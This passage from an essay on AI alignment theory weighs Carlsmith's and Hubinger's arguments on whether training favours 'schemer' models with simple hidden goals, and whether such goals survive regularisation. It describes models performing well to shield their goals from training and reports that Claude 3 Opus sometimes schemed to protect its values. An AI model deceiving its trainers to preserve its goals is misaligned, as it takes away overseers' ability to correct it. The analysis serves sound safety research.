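For fine-tuning, the case depends on aligned goals being easy to specify. A model trained on human text already has concepts such as following instructions and respecting ethical limits, so a small change could turn them into its goal. Training long-term goals would be harder. Scheming is only worthwhile if the model cares about what happens after training ends, so gradually lengthening the period it cares about brings no reward until that point.

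A model that adopts its developers' goal but misunderstands it would not be a schemer, because it would have no separate goal to hide. Later examples could correct the misunderstanding. A schemer needs separate concepts of what it wants and what its developers want, and it must acquire its own goal before training leads it to adopt theirs.

This argument is reasonable for models trained first on text and then on short tasks. It is less reassuring if developers train agents to pursue projects over months or years, although they would probably begin with shorter tasks. Hubinger expects a different order, in which a model understands its training while its own goals are still rough. If training led to the same model whatever the model learned first, the order would not affect the simplicity argument.

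### Why schemers would not all want hydrogen

Very strong selection for simple goals should produce schemers that want something like hydrogen. If pointers to all concepts are about equally simple, a schemer's goal should instead be close to a random choice from everything it has a concept of. Neither prediction fits the usual stories about schemers, in which a model trained to collect gold coins comes to want gold things for all time. Carlsmith adds that human goals are connected to reproduction in ways we can understand, though the outcome of evolution may depend heavily on the path it took.

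The little evidence from real models also suggests a connection to training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, schemed to protect values about animal welfare in some situations and about avoiding harm in others. Neither looks like the simplest goal a model could have. This is one model, and it rarely schemed, but we would not expect these values if training strongly selected for simple goals.

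Concepts that matter in training may be simpler to turn into goals, which would explain why a schemer wanted gold instead of hydrogen. But the developers' goal and the reward matter more in training than almost anything else, so they would become simpler as well. The simplicity argument works only if some schemer's goal is still simpler than both.

### Whether a schemer's goal would survive

The other puzzle in Carlsmith's analysis is that a schemer can't protect its goal by performing well if training keeps simplifying that goal. Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that good performance does protect the goal, because a schemer performs equally well whatever its goal, so gradient descent can't improve performance by changing it. He makes an exception for regularisation, meaning pressures such as weight decay that act on the weights regardless of performance.

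That exception is the pressure the simplicity argument relies on. Regularisation strong enough to replace a complicated goal with a simple one also weakens the motive for scheming. If regularisation is weak, the schemer's goal can survive, but so can an aligned goal.

Hubinger has replied that the model need not expect its behaviour to protect its goal directly. It might reason that it should perform well in case it turns out to be the model that training's biases favour. Carlsmith answers that a model has no reason to think this if it can tell that its goal is not the simplest. Only the model that wants hydrogen already has the simplest goal, which would make it safe from further simplification.

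A schemer's goal could still survive if the pressure towards simplicity were strong early in training and weak later, for instance because the learning rate fell. A model might also scheme without expecting its exact goal to survive, if it expected other AI systems to have similar goals or wanted AI systems in general to gain power. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously, but points out that some of them require much more specific goals. Fewer goals could then lead to scheming, which would reduce schemers' advantage in simplicity.
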